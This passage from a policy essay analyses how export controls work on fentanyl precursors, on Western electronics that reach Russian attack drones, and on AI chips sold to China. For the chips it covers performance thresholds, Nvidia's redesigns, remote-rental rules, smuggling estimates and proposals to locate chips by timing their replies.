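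The same reasoning applies to fentanyl, even for someone who doubts most of the claims about China. Opioid deaths fell by about 25,000 between 2023 and 2024. If precursor controls caused only a tenth of that drop, they prevented about 2,500 deaths in one year. Lawful users lose very little when governments restrict a chemical with a recorded world trade of two grams. The case for controlling the solvents in Table II is weaker because delays in supplying them affect ordinary factories.

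A temporary shortage can also do harm. Dealers may stretch a scarce drug with sedatives whose effects naloxone does not reverse. People who have used weaker fentanyl for a year may lose some of their tolerance, which raises their risk of overdose if the supply recovers. Vangelov and colleagues recommend expanding treatment while the drug is scarce, so that fewer people would be at risk if the supply recovers.

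## Ordinary electronics in Russian missiles and drones

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition of 39 governments has tried to keep small electronic parts from reaching Russian weapons factories. Most of these are cheap, ordinary parts such as memory chips, voltage regulators, satellite-navigation receivers, and microcontrollers, the single-chip computers that run washing machines and car windows. Like the controls on drug precursors, these caused a shortage that later eased.

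On 12 August 2026 Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-4, a Russian jet-powered attack drone, over Kyiv region. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found nearly 100 foreign parts inside, 12 of which carried codes showing when they left the factory. All 12 dated from 2024 or later. Seven were from 2026, including timing chips with the markings of the American company CTS and a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics, headquartered in Switzerland.

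### What investigators find in the wreckage

Ukrainian military intelligence publishes a database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, that listed 6,107 parts from 208 weapons on 30 September 2026. Ukraine's prosecutors have catalogued more than 16,000 parts, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). The two counts probably overlap. Both grow whenever investigators examine more wreckage, so they don't show whether Russia is getting more parts or fewer.

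Inspections of individual weapons are more informative. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) presents fieldwork by Conflict Armament Research, a British investigative organisation. Its teams photograph the parts, record their markings, and ask the manufacturers to identify the buyers. They can reach only some of the wreckage, and some markings are counterfeit. A brand also doesn't show where a chip was made, because many companies design chips that are made in other countries.

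The table combines some of these inspections with newer ones described in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026). The Geran drones are derived from the Iranian Shahed.

| Weapon | Recovered | Parts counted | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Shahed-136-type drones | 2022–2024 | More than 1,400 with an identifiable maker | All but 15 foreign |
| Kh-69 cruise missile | August 2024 | 466 | Almost half Russian |
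| Geran-4 drone | August 2026 | 98 foreign parts | 76 American, 10 Chinese, 12 other |
| Geran-5 drone | September 2026 | 115 foreign parts | 81 American, 11 Chinese, 23 other |

The Kh-69 offers some evidence that Russia has replaced imports with its own parts. Only 29% of the missile's components dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those dated 2023 and 94% of those dated 2024. Part of this change may come from slower deliveries of foreign parts, since Russia built the missile in spring 2024 and the newest ones had less time to arrive. Either explanation suggests that the controls had some effect on missiles.

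The replacements in drones are mostly Chinese. By May 2026 Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics found in the Geran-2, the older propeller-driven model, but American brands still supplied more than 70% in the Geran-4 and Geran-5. A Chinese manufacturer builds the flight computers for both newer models to order for Alabuga, the Russian industrial zone that assembles the drones, but those computers contain Western chips.

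### The controls on a sale to Hong Kong

The coalition's main guide to these goods is the Common High Priority List, which the United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom drew up together. It consists of 50 six-digit customs codes, the numbers that traders already put on shipping documents. The table shows the number of codes in each tier, based on BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024).

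| Tier | Codes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Processors, memory chips, amplifiers |
| 2 | 5 | Network equipment, navigation receivers, capacitors |
| 3.A | 16 | Diodes, transistors, connectors, digital cameras |
| 3.B | 9 | Ball bearings, aircraft parts, telescopic sights |
| 4.A | 11 | Chip-making machines, printed circuits, oscilloscopes |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled lathes and milling machines |

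Tier 1 chips have the highest priority because Russia makes few of them and relatively few companies elsewhere make them. Conflict Armament Research found that more than 90% of the parts in its sample fell under the list. The list's breadth helps explain this high share, since one of the four Tier 1 codes covers nearly every integrated circuit that the other three leave out.

Suppose a European manufacturer sells 20,000 microcontrollers to a distributor in Hong Kong. Their customs code is in Tier 1, but the list itself does not make the sale an offence. It serves as a warning to check the buyer more carefully than the manufacturer otherwise would for such a cheap product. According to Hayes, British officials go further and ask exporters of listed goods to prove they made such checks, under threat of prosecution for breaking the separate sanctions on Russia.

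The military end-use rule in the EU's catch-all clause depends on what the exporter knows, and this manufacturer knows only that it is selling to a distributor in Hong Kong. The rule also covers only countries under an arms embargo, and the EU's definition leaves out its old embargo on China, so knowing that a Chinese arms company wanted the chips would not alone trigger it. American rules likewise let exporters ship many low-technology parts without a licence unless the destination is under embargo or the buyer or use is forbidden, but they also cover some chips made abroad.

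Hayes proposes a broader end-use rule for listed and unlisted goods that would apply when an exporter has reason to suspect a forbidden use. The rule would help with buyers who look suspicious, but not with parts made outside the countries that adopt it.

EU law extends export controls to the buyer's resales by requiring exporters of high-priority goods to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most countries outside the coalition. The German chipmaker Infineon puts a "No Russia" clause in its distribution agreements and prints the ban on every delivery note, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond*. More than 20 Russian trading companies still imported Infineon products in 2024, mainly from wholesalers in China, Hong Kong and Turkey. The clause gives Infineon a reason to drop a distributor that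 breaks it, but a trader two sales later has no contract with Infineon and may never see the delivery note.

If investigators identify that trader, the EU can add it to a list of companies, and EU exporters then face tighter restrictions on selling it dual-use goods. The law firm Gleiss Lutz compares this method to American secondary sanctions because it pressures foreign companies that have no legal duty to follow EU rules. The Council of the European Union added 60 entities to the list in April 2026 and another 51 in July. McCann FitzGerald's *Closing the Loopholes* counts at least 27 of the July additions outside Russia, 14 of them in China and Hong Kong.

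A blacklisted trader can be replaced quickly. Hong Kong does not require a company to have a physical office there, or its ultimate owner to be a resident. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, which would have made new subsidiaries less useful. It suspended the rule on 10 November, and the rule was then due to return a year later, according to Mondaq's *Current state of US export controls* (2025).

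The EU can also restrict sales to a whole country. It first did so in April 2026, when it barred exports of certain metal-cutting machines and other goods to Kyrgyzstan because traders there kept sending them on to Russia. Sanctions lawyer Alex Prezanti doubts that the EU would do the same to China, because that would amount to a trade war with a far more important partner.

American corporate penalties over exports to Russia have been small. The law firm Gibson Dunn counted six since January 2025, totaling $5.6 million, according to YAC News. Over the same period, BIS fined one company, Applied Materials, $252 million for exports to China. These figures do not show how many violations occurred in either trade, but they give a seller of cheap parts little reason to fear a large fine over Russia.

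### The route of an Austrian sensor

One of the Geran-2 drones that Russia launched in 2025 landed without exploding, and Ukrainian military intelligence took it apart. One of the servo drives, small motors that move the drone's control surfaces, contained a rotation sensor dating from 2024 from the Austrian company ams-OSRAM.

The Kyiv Independent and its partners then reconstructed its route:

1. In July 2024, ams-OSRAM delivered the sensor to a company in Hong Kong.
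2. The sensor went on to a company in China, which ams-OSRAM regarded as the end user. The contract prohibited military use.
3. The Chinese company either resold the sensor or built it into a larger device.
4. The Kupol plant in the Russian city of Izhevsk fitted the servo drive into the drone.

The manufacturer confirmed the first two steps. The reporters inferred the third from leaked Russian customs records, which show no ams-OSRAM deliveries after early 2024. The sensor therefore probably entered Russia inside a finished servo drive, whose customs form would not have listed it.

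None of the controls clearly applied to the last sale. The Austrian company had a named end user and a contract, and a Chinese company that sells a servo drive to Russia does not break Chinese law just because the EU restricts the sensor inside. A similar case involved no export from Europe. Bosch made a spark plug at one of its factories in China in the summer of 2024 and sold it there, and the plug reached the same drone inside a Chinese engine.

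Older cases followed a similar path. *The global supply trail that leads to Russia’s killer drones* (Grey, Tamman and Zholobova, 2022) traced supplies for the Orlan-10 surveillance drone to an office above a Hong Kong market and a house in suburban Florida. Conflict Armament Research traced parts from a North Korean missile to a European company that had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong, which supplied wholesalers in China.

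### Imports and prices

The Kyiv School of Economics tracks Russia's imports under the 50 priority codes. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures, so its researchers add up what other countries report selling to Russia. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, April 2026 edition) shows that imports fell to well under half their pre-invasion average soon after the controls began. By late 2022, sales from China had started to make up some of the loss. Total imports have not returned to their pre-war level, even though a country at war needs more of these goods.

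These figures probably overstate the fall. The United Arab Emirates publishes no usable data, and the school's comparison with individual customs records suggests that others, especially China and Hong Kong, under-report their sales. Governments that fear sanctions also have a reason to hide this trade, so the data are likely to be least reliable for the places where most evasion happens.

Russia had more trouble replacing some goods than others. Before the war it bought about $20 million of Tier 1 chips a month from the Netherlands, rising to $63 million in December 2021, apparently to build a stockpile. Hong Kong later became the largest source of these chips, but its monthly sales barely match what the Netherlands alone used to supply. Russia found new sellers of bearings and optical parts in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and its imports of these goods probably fell very little.

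India provides the best evidence that pressure on intermediaries can work. Its monthly sales of Tier 3.A goods to Russia rose from at most about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July about handling payments for such trade, and by September sales had fallen to $7 million. The warning probably worked because an Indian bank could lose far more from American sanctions than it can earn from handling payments for electronics. Risinger and colleagues also attribute some of the fall to efforts by Russia and India to balance their trade.

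In the July edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) calculated that Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid in 2025, a premium of about 300%. Across all its suppliers, however, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price for most of the war, and this premium seems to have fallen recently.

The two premiums differ because they use different benchmarks and because some suppliers outside China charge Russia little extra. Neither isolates the cost of the controls. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, possibly because it was buying better products, and a single customs code covers both cheap microcontrollers and expensive processors. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that the results depend heavily on the method and make no claim about cause.

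### A failure, or a tax and a delay

People who think the controls failed can point to the growth in Russia's drone production. Hayes cites an estimate that Russia's Alabuga plant made at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones from January to August 2024, or about 590 a month. By the end of 2025, Russia was making 3,000 a month, according to Ukrainian air force figures. Output clearly grew a great deal, though perhaps less than fivefold, because the 2024 figure is a minimum for one plant.

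The Kyiv School of Economics concludes instead that the controls "drastically reduced Russia's access" to these goods. Both conclusions can be true, because Russia could have given weapons plants priority for scarce chips and left civilian factories without them. Total imports would then fall while drone production rose. Russia might also have built even more drones without the controls.

The effect on drone production depends on the size of the premium. Suppose a drone costs $50,000, including $5,000 of foreign electronics at ordinary prices. A 50% premium on the electronics adds $2,500, so a factory with a fixed budget can build about 5% fewer drones. A 300% premium adds $15,000, so the factory can build about 23% fewer.

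Delay is easier to check, because a part's date code shows the longest it can have spent in transit. The newest timing chips in the Geran-4 left the factory in March 2026, and the drone was over Ukraine by mid-August, so transport, assembly and launch took less than six months. The newest parts show the fastest route rather than the typical one, but they are hard to reconcile with a long delay in 2026.

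Researchers could settle the dispute if they knew how many weapons Russian factories planned but could not build because parts came late or cost too much. That number would have to come from production plans and records of stoppages, which outsiders have not seen. UN inspectors got comparable records from Iraq only after its defeat. The closest available substitute would be to track parts with the same part number, comparing what Russian importers and ordinary buyers pay for them and checking how old they are when they reach the factory. Leaked customs records and date codes on recovered parts could supply some of this data.

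On present evidence, the controls caused a shortage in 2022 and have made many of these goods more expensive since then, but they have not visibly limited drone production. Raising Russia's costs may still be worthwhile if it costs the coalition less than it costs Russia, but it is much less than the governments promised when they set out to cut off the supply.

### The transfer tests on cheap chips

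Officials cannot usefully count these chips. Factories make them by the billion, usually without serial numbers, so a date code can identify a week's production but not an individual sale. Customs officers see only the code for a broad class of goods, and a chip inside a servo drive does not appear on the form.

Neither the type nor the quantity of parts ordered shows that a purchase is dangerous. The same timing chip can go into a router or a drone. Ukrainian intelligence counted 112 foreign parts in one Geran-2 and 294 in another, so 3,000 drones a month would need about 340,000 to 880,000 parts. But China buys so many of these goods from coalition countries that Risinger and colleagues consider resales to Russia impossible to detect in the totals. A large order stands out much more in the small market for thiodiglycol.

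These chips do best on the test of whether an input is hard to replace, though only for a time. American brands still dominate the newest drones, which suggests that engineers cannot immediately find Chinese equivalents for every part. In the Geran-2, they have already found equivalents for many. A control on a particular chip may therefore work until the next redesign.

Nobody can see or stop a chip's use after it is sold. A microcontroller in a washing machine, for example, sends no information back to its maker. When reporters asked CTS, STMicroelectronics and the American company Vishay how their parts had got into the Geran-4, CTS did not reply and the other two gave no explanation. Investigators usually learn a chip's final use from the weapon's wreckage.

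Conflict Armament Research found the brands of about 300 manufacturers, but many of the hundreds of supply chains it traced led back to a handful of large distributors. Watching those distributors is far more practical than watching every factory or every small trader in Hong Kong. However, they often lack the information they need to recognise a suspicious order. The manufacturer may have that information, such as which other distributors the same buyer has approached or which parts have turned up in weapons.

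Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's presidential envoy for sanctions, has asked manufacturers to send staff to Kyiv to examine recovered parts and identify the distributors that handled them. This is probably the easiest improvement available, since it uses existing evidence and needs no new law. Its effect would be limited, however, because Russian dealers openly advertise Western chips from all the main manufacturers. When The Kyiv Independent tried to order some on behalf of a Russian arms maker, it received many offers.

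## Export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export to China the chips used to train and run large AI systems. BIS, the export-control office, wanted to keep the Chinese military from using the chips to design weapons, analyse intelligence and plan operations. The controls are a form of scheduling that sets a performance level instead of naming items. Any chip above that level needs a licence, whoever the buyer is.

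AI chips are easier to control with an export list than the cheap electronics in Russian drones are. One chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the AI chips sold on the open market. But a chip company can get around the list by reducing whichever feature the rule measures, which is easier than finding a substitute for a controlled chemical.

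### How BIS scores a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Without a density limit, a company could replace one large chip with several small ones, each below the TPP limit, for the buyer to wire together.

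Since October 2023, exporting a data-centre chip to China has required a licence if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The H100 exceeds both the 4,800 and 5.92 thresholds more than threefold. Exporters could send weaker chips in a lower tier to China after notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), unless it objected. That tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

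The table applies these rules to Nvidia's chips, using the company's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB per second) | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
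| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Free |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 8.7 | No dedicated link | Free | Controlled |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | 4,707 | 7.7 | No dedicated link | Not yet on sale | Free |

### Three redesigns and a gaming card

The 2022 rule covered only chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed matters because the chips training a large model must constantly exchange results. About a month after the rule appeared, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with slower links but the same computing speed. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

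The slower links were not a serious obstacle. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. BIS had brought both chips under control in October 2023 by dropping link speed from the test, but Chinese companies kept the ones they had already bought.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just under the lower tier, with a TPP of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400. BIS had restricted arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, and the H20 has only 15% of the H100's. But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, and memory speed often limits how fast a finished model can answer users. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, then said in July that it would grant licences.

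The 2023 limits also covered the RTX 4090, a Nvidia graphics card for video gamers. The rules exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800, and the RTX 4090's is 5,285. The card does the kind of arithmetic that AI needs, and a small company can put several in one server. In response, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D, which has fewer working circuits and a TPP about 2% below the limit.

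Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 chips resemble the designer precursors that drug traffickers order, except that Nvidia sold them openly and legally. A control list can have some effect even when a seller designs around it, because the redesigned chip may be less capable. The H20 is much weaker for training, but the A800 and H800 lost far less training performance. The A800 remained free to export for about a year and the H800 for about seven months, which gave Chinese developers enough time to stock up.

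### The rules in December 2026

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse any licence to export these chips to China. Under the new rule in the Federal Register (2026), it considers applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and better memory, falls within those limits, as does AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. The limits exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

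An exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- Its shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what it ships to American customers.
- The sale must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must run know-your-customer checks, which establish who its own customers are, and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
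- The application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The cap limits China's share of shipments but not the total number of chips it can receive. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, more than one estimate of all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 (450,000). Licensed chips would at least have a known owner. So far the policy has produced little trade. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

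The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for firms with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they operate. BIS issued further guidance on Chinese-owned firms abroad in May 2026. Companies had reason to be confused about the rules outside China, because the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide, in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the plan.

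A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally withdrew most of that plan. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS cited the risk of diversion. A licence requirement lets officials examine a sale before the chips leave, but it also makes buyers such as a Brazilian university wait for a decision because of smuggling in Asia.

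BIS has left another gap in its controls by extending the suspension of its rule on subsidiaries of Entity List companies. The rule was due to take effect again in November, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it to 10 January 2027. The performance limits still apply to those subsidiaries.

Congress may soon tighten the chip rules by statute. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act deals with tracking chips after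 export.

### Checking what an installed chip is for

The performance limits do not depend on the buyer's purpose, so BIS has added a catch-all layer that does. In May 2025 it issued guidance on chips that train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A company may need a licence, even for a destination that otherwise requires none, if it knows that the chips will train such a model for a customer headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. That can apply to:

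- an exporter selling chips to a cloud company, which rents out computing over the internet
- a company that already has the chips and changes their use
- an American who supports the training without supplying any chips

The red flags BIS published with the guidance include customers that bought no advanced chips before October 2022 and customers whose owners or address the exporter cannot establish. Exporters should also check that a data centre has enough electricity to run the chips it ordered. Ten thousand H100s need well over ten megawatts, so a buyer with an ordinary office connection probably will not run them there.

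These checks help an exporter detect diversion by showing that a data centre does not exist or is too small. They reveal much less about how a real data centre is used. A working facility in Malaysia with a proper power supply would pass all of them, whatever models its customers trained.

An inspector visiting a data centre would also struggle to tell what its chips were being used for. A chemical inspector can look for suspicious waste or equipment, but server racks look the same and draw similar power whether they are training a translation system or one that identifies military targets in satellite images. The inspector would have to examine the software and data, which the customer would want to keep secret and may have encrypted. Even the developer may not know the end use, because a general model trained for business can later be adapted for an army.

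The guidance is still useful because it gives prosecutors a case when an email or an informant reveals the purpose, and it discourages companies from taking openly military work. But it depends on evidence about people, and officials are unlikely to get much of that from the chips.

### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on a data centre in another country, sending its data and code over the internet, and downloading the trained model. Because the chips never enter China, this was often legal for several years. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott telling senators of reports that Chinese developers used advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

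The November 2026 rule addresses these rentals. BIS (2026) described the rule's aim as stopping companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, equal to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s.

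Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 5,000 H200s and rents 500 of them, about 7.9 million TPP, to a Chinese company. This is below the threshold. If it rents another 500 to a second Chinese company, the total reaches 15.8 million TPP and the licence requirement applies. The requirement covers even chips the data centre already has, if it is changing their use. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so the owner cannot avoid it by moving half the chips to a connected building.

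Chinese customers could instead rent 500 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would be adequate for many smaller jobs but inconvenient for training one very large model, which requires the chips to exchange results quickly. A customer could also hide its Chinese parent behind a company in a third country. The rule depends on what the supplier knows, and Iraq's brokers showed how easily an intermediary can keep a supplier from knowing.

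One advantage of the threshold is that it leaves small customers alone. A Chinese start-up that rents 50 chips does not by itself require anyone to apply for a licence. Data centres already above the threshold had 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of those data centres' earlier rentals could be challenged, so the companies may contest the rule.

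The rule licenses the movement or use of the chips. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December. Faisal does not list it among the three bills for the defence package. However, the AI Overwatch Act contains language against the same practice, so Congress may adopt the idea without passing the Remote Access Security Act.

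Rented chips are in one respect easier to control than sold ones. The cloud company can see who pays and how much computing they use, and it can cut them off at once. A chemical supplier cannot stop a customer from using chemicals it has already delivered.

### How many chips smugglers move

A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller between its American designer and its final user. Most of the factories are outside the United States, so American officers can seldom stop the chips. Court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, according to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

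The exposed schemes set a minimum for total smuggling. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) have built statistical models that use reports of these schemes to estimate how much smuggling went undetected. Feldgoise notes that it matters a great deal whether the hidden share is 50% or 90%. If investigators had found 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 in the first case and 500,000 in the second.

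One estimate is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In June 2025, CNAS estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024 alone, with a middle estimate of 140,000. These estimates suggest that smuggling is large, but they are too uncertain to show whether a new rule has reduced it.

Prosecutions provide firmer evidence about individual schemes. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which cites NBC. If each chip and its share of the server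 cost $40,000, which is a guess, that would be about 60,000 chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally. Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so.

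That statement is about belief, and the catch-all clause also depends on belief. Since deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge, investigators will want to know what checks Nvidia made and what its staff found. Nvidia is cooperating with the inquiries. It has created a chief compliance officer role and, according to Faisal, will require many foreign cloud customers to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can track its chips.

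The Chinese military seems to have needed far fewer chips than the smuggling totals suggest. Reuters searched Chinese tender documents in January 2024 and found that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the ban, mostly in very small numbers. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which the United States restricts for its military links, bought six A100s in May 2023. Even a control that let through only one chip in ten thousand would not prevent such purchases. The performance limits can restrict China's total computing power, but they are a poor way to deny a few chips to a particular laboratory.

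### Chips made in China

The controls have also pushed Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers, especially Huawei. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The smuggling estimate averages 225,000 chips a year, so smugglers may have supplied China with about as many advanced chips as its leading manufacturer did. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The 910C has roughly four-fifths of the H100's arithmetic speed.

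Some of Huawei's supply came from outside China. The think tank CSIS reported in March 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million pieces of silicon for an earlier Ascend chip, for customers that concealed Huawei's role. Iraq's oil-refining organisation had hidden its chemical purchases in a similar way. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which requires factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip until somebody shows otherwise.

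This presumption is a clever way to deter wilful ignorance, because a factory gains nothing by not asking. It is practical only because so few factories can make these chips, and regulators could not impose the same duty on every maker of solvents.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Officials could enforce the controls better if they knew where exported chips were. In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assessed several ways of locating them and favored one in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply.

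The method works because no signal travels faster than light. In glass fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip could not be there even if the signal travelled by radio, which is about one and a half times as fast as fibre.

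A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key that it never reveals, because otherwise any computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shanghai.

Feldgoise and colleagues compared this timing method with physical inspections, videos, chips sent in by post, inventory software and satellite positioning. They judged only timing and physical inspection to be sufficiently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than ten million combinations of conditions, and timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in all of them. CSET calls the cost of a location system "feasible but non-trivial", and recommends following up suspicious results with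 an inspection.

CSET also thinks that supporters have paid too little attention to the method's "significant shortcomings". A server cannot time a chip that is disconnected from the internet, and a chip that does not respond may be stolen, broken or in a warehouse. Timing is also too imprecise to locate chips near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, and a signal can cover that distance and return in less than two milliseconds, which is shorter than some ordinary network delays. Smugglers who extract a chip's secret code can use another device near the server to impersonate the chip. A prohibited customer may also use a chip over the internet without moving it from its approved location.

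The system would still produce leads, which BIS badly needs. If 2,000 chips in one data centre stop responding in the same week, an investigator knows where to go and whom to ask. CSET expects smugglers to spend money on evading the checks, which may deter some of them, although Feldgoise thinks the size of that effect can't be known. CSET recommends that one body track where each chip should be, even as it changes hands, and that an independent organisation run the servers. Both recommendations seem right, since the records may otherwise end with the first buyer.

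Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In March 2026, a House committee approved a version that would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism within a year of enactment. The Commerce Department could choose the method, such as timing or on-site audits. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia staff privately agreed they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Three security companies have written in support of the bill, but they develop location technology and expect to profit.

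Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Act calls for only "periodic" audits, so a data centre might know when to expect one. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. Chips are easier to move than chemical reactors, and an owner could borrow some for the day of the audit. Unannounced audits that check serial numbers would prevent this at little extra cost.

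### Are chips the precursors of AI?

AI chips meet two of the transfer tests, being countable and coming from few makers, better than any other input considered so far. Nvidia and AMD know roughly how many they sell, and each chip can carry a unique identifier. TSMC makes nearly all of the best chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest patterns. The chips are also hard to replace, as Huawei's limited output shows, though replacing them gets easier each year. They can even be controlled to some extent after sale, which is hardly ever possible with chemicals.

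Unlike chemical precursors, AI chips are not consumed in use. A weapons plant uses up its precursors and has to stop if deliveries stop. Drug labs depend on deliveries in the same way, which is why closing two suppliers in 1995 could make methamphetamine scarce. A data centre can run the same chips for years. If all smuggling stopped tomorrow, the chips already in China would keep working, and the controls would only limit how fast the stock grew.

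Inspectors cannot detect misuse of AI chips with a mass balance, which checks for missing material, because a data centre has just as many chips after training a weapons model as before. Officials would have to audit computing time instead, which requires records from the operator.

Chemical weapons precursors have few dangerous products. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be made into mustard gas. The same AI chip can help design weapons or read intercepted messages, and it can also do harmless work across the economy. Regulators can tell a large AI developer from a gamer by the type of chip each buys, but they cannot tell a weapons designer from a hospital that way. Quantity does not help much either, because the largest buyers are mostly ordinary technology companies and a military laboratory may need only a few chips.

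Chips survive use and can be put to many uses, so they are more like the reactors in a chemical plant than the chemicals that go into them. The Australia Group has long controlled such production equipment. The comparison suggests that governments should focus less on each sale and more on who operates a large installation, and should expect to monitor it for as long as it runs.

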